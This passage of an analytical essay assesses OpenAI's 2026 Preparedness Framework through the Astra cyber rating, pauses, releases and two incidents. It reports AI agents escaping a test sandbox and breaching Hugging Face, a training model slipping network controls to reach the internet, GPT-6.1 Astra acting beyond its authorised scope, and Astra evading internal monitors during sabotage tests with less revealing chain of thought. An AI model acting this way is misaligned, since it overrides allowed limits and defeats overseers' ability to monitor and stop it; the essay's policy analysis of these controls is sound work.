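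These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, and a company is most likely to have fixed the failure it already knows about. Another safeguard, which OpenAI partly relies on, became weaker at the same time. OpenAI reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra's is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal incriminating information. When OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

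Even a perfect test of a safeguard would not measure harm, because an attacker whom Astra refuses may still succeed with another company's model.

### Why the absence of a disaster proves little

Companies have had frameworks since 2023, and there is no publicly known AI-enabled catastrophe of the kind the frameworks mainly address. This is weak evidence that the frameworks work, because such catastrophes would probably have been rare without them.

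Suppose frameworks cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. These figures are invented, but a policy that halved the risk would be well worth having. The chance of three catastrophe-free years would be about 94% without frameworks and 97% with them. Someone who began 50% confident that frameworks have this effect would be only 50.8% confident after three such years.

There may also have been no catastrophe in these years because the models were not dangerous enough, few people tried to misuse them, or attackers could not get the necessary materials. A single catastrophe would not show whether frameworks reduce risk either, because it might involve a company with no framework, or happen even though frameworks had prevented several others.

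Near misses and smaller incidents are more informative because they happen more often and can show which step failed. OpenAI had a serious incident and a near miss in 2026 and published enough about both for a partial test of its framework.

### OpenAI's framework in 2026

| When | What happened | Part the framework played |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents under test broke into Hugging Face | Did not clearly cover the situation |
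| After the breach | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | At most a partial reason |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Prompted the decision |
| 1–3 September | OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it with limited access to its advanced cyber abilities | Required safeguards, which OpenAI chose |
| September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | No visible part |
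| By November | OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | No visible part |

The framework's influence is easiest to see in the decision of 7 August. A few days of tests had shown a large advance in Astra's cyber abilities, and OpenAI concluded overnight that it could not rule out the Critical level. At this level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It presented these steps as applying the framework.

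The framework's wording supports this account. OpenAI had promised to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal finding. A company without such a rule could have spent August debating whether the evidence justified any delay.

But the framework only partly prepared OpenAI. It did not specify safeguards for the Critical level, so the company had to work them out after it had built a model that might need them.

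The two-week pause in training is harder to attribute to the framework. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to slow down. Two weeks later, it said it had paused in response to the breach, to give itself time to strengthen its training systems. The framework had no rule that called for a general pause on the latest models if one escaped its test environment.

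The framework visibly influenced Astra's release. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the standard the framework sets. The company initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Limiting access to trusted users is one type of safeguard the framework describes.

OpenAI did much the same in November with a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Giving defenders a head start could reduce risk in a measurable way, since attackers can no longer use a flaw once users have installed the fix. It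 is unclear how much the framework contributed, because a company selling security tools has other reasons to vet its customers, and nobody knows how widely OpenAI would have released the model without a framework.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting case because OpenAI gave up a planned release. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI wrote that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet "our safety standards". Those standards include more than the framework, since the company had introduced new requirements since July, such as safety cases and stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

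The Safety Advisory Group may have reviewed the decision. But the reported problem was that the model did things without permission, which a capability threshold isn't designed to catch because it is based on how much a model can do.

### The breach as a test

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test of their cyber abilities. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so the strictest part of the framework did not apply.

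For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development. It also requires safeguards against the model acting on its own, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". Because a test is not obviously a deployment, the framework did not clearly require OpenAI to protect its tests in the same way as its products, although OpenAI could have interpreted the rule broadly and done so.

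OpenAI had foreseen this type of failure. In the same framework, it warned that a model able to get past sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. But it had not clearly required protection at the stage where the failure happened.

Tests of dangerous abilities need particular protection because a good test removes the model's refusals and gives it the best available tools. The model can therefore be at its most dangerous during testing.

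The breach fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could fairly say that the framework was never meant to prevent an incident of this size. But a more capable model that escaped in the same way could do far more damage, so a plan for preventing catastrophes has to include keeping models contained while the company tests them.

OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties, from May 2026, may have come closer to covering the breach. It covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally that might get around its oversight. Agents that escape their test environment seem to fit that description, though "in some cases" leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide which cases count.

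OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps before July. After the agents breached Hugging Face, the company replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay suggests that OpenAI would have had plenty of time to stop them. However, the company already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

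A better test came in September, when an OpenAI model in training got around the network controls and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post. The report also describes a new control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

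Isolation had failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed while the training run was still under way. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a company's safeguards reduced harm, although nobody knows what the model would have done if left alone. It is weaker evidence for the framework, which is meant to make the company act before an accident. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring because of the July breach, and described the changes as extending beyond the framework it had at the time.

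### Preparation and self-regulation

Karnofsky argues for if-then commitments mainly because they let a company agree on a response before it needs one. OpenAI claims this benefit for its own framework, which it describes as a guide for "identifying progress in capability and then planning" what to do. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 supports the claim, because the company had a definition to compare with its test results, a group responsible for judging them, and a reason to act even without proof of danger.

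The opposing argument is that this still leaves the company to regulate itself. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers think the problems of voluntary self-governance call for outside audits, verification and common standards, including Wang and colleagues, who studied the White House commitments. The 2026 edition also mentions the argument that developers' incentives do not favour thorough risk management.

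A published framework can make self-regulation look more credible than it is. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework, assigned Astra's rating, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient, but its announcement of that decision sounded like the result of an inspection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, evaluated the model's alignment. Their findings could inform the decision or embarrass the company, but under the framework OpenAI's leadership has the final say.

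Both arguments can be right, because a company can prepare well and still be the wrong body to make the final decision. The events of 2026 best support the case for preparation where a model approached a threshold that OpenAI had already defined. They do not show that a framework can make a company give up something it badly wants. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, and when it did hold back a model, the framework had no visible role in that decision.

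The critics have the stronger case on who should decide, but the audits they propose might not have prevented the July breach. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI was following its framework could have concluded that it was, because the framework did not clearly require full protection during tests. To catch the problem, the auditor would have needed the authority to judge the framework itself inadequate.
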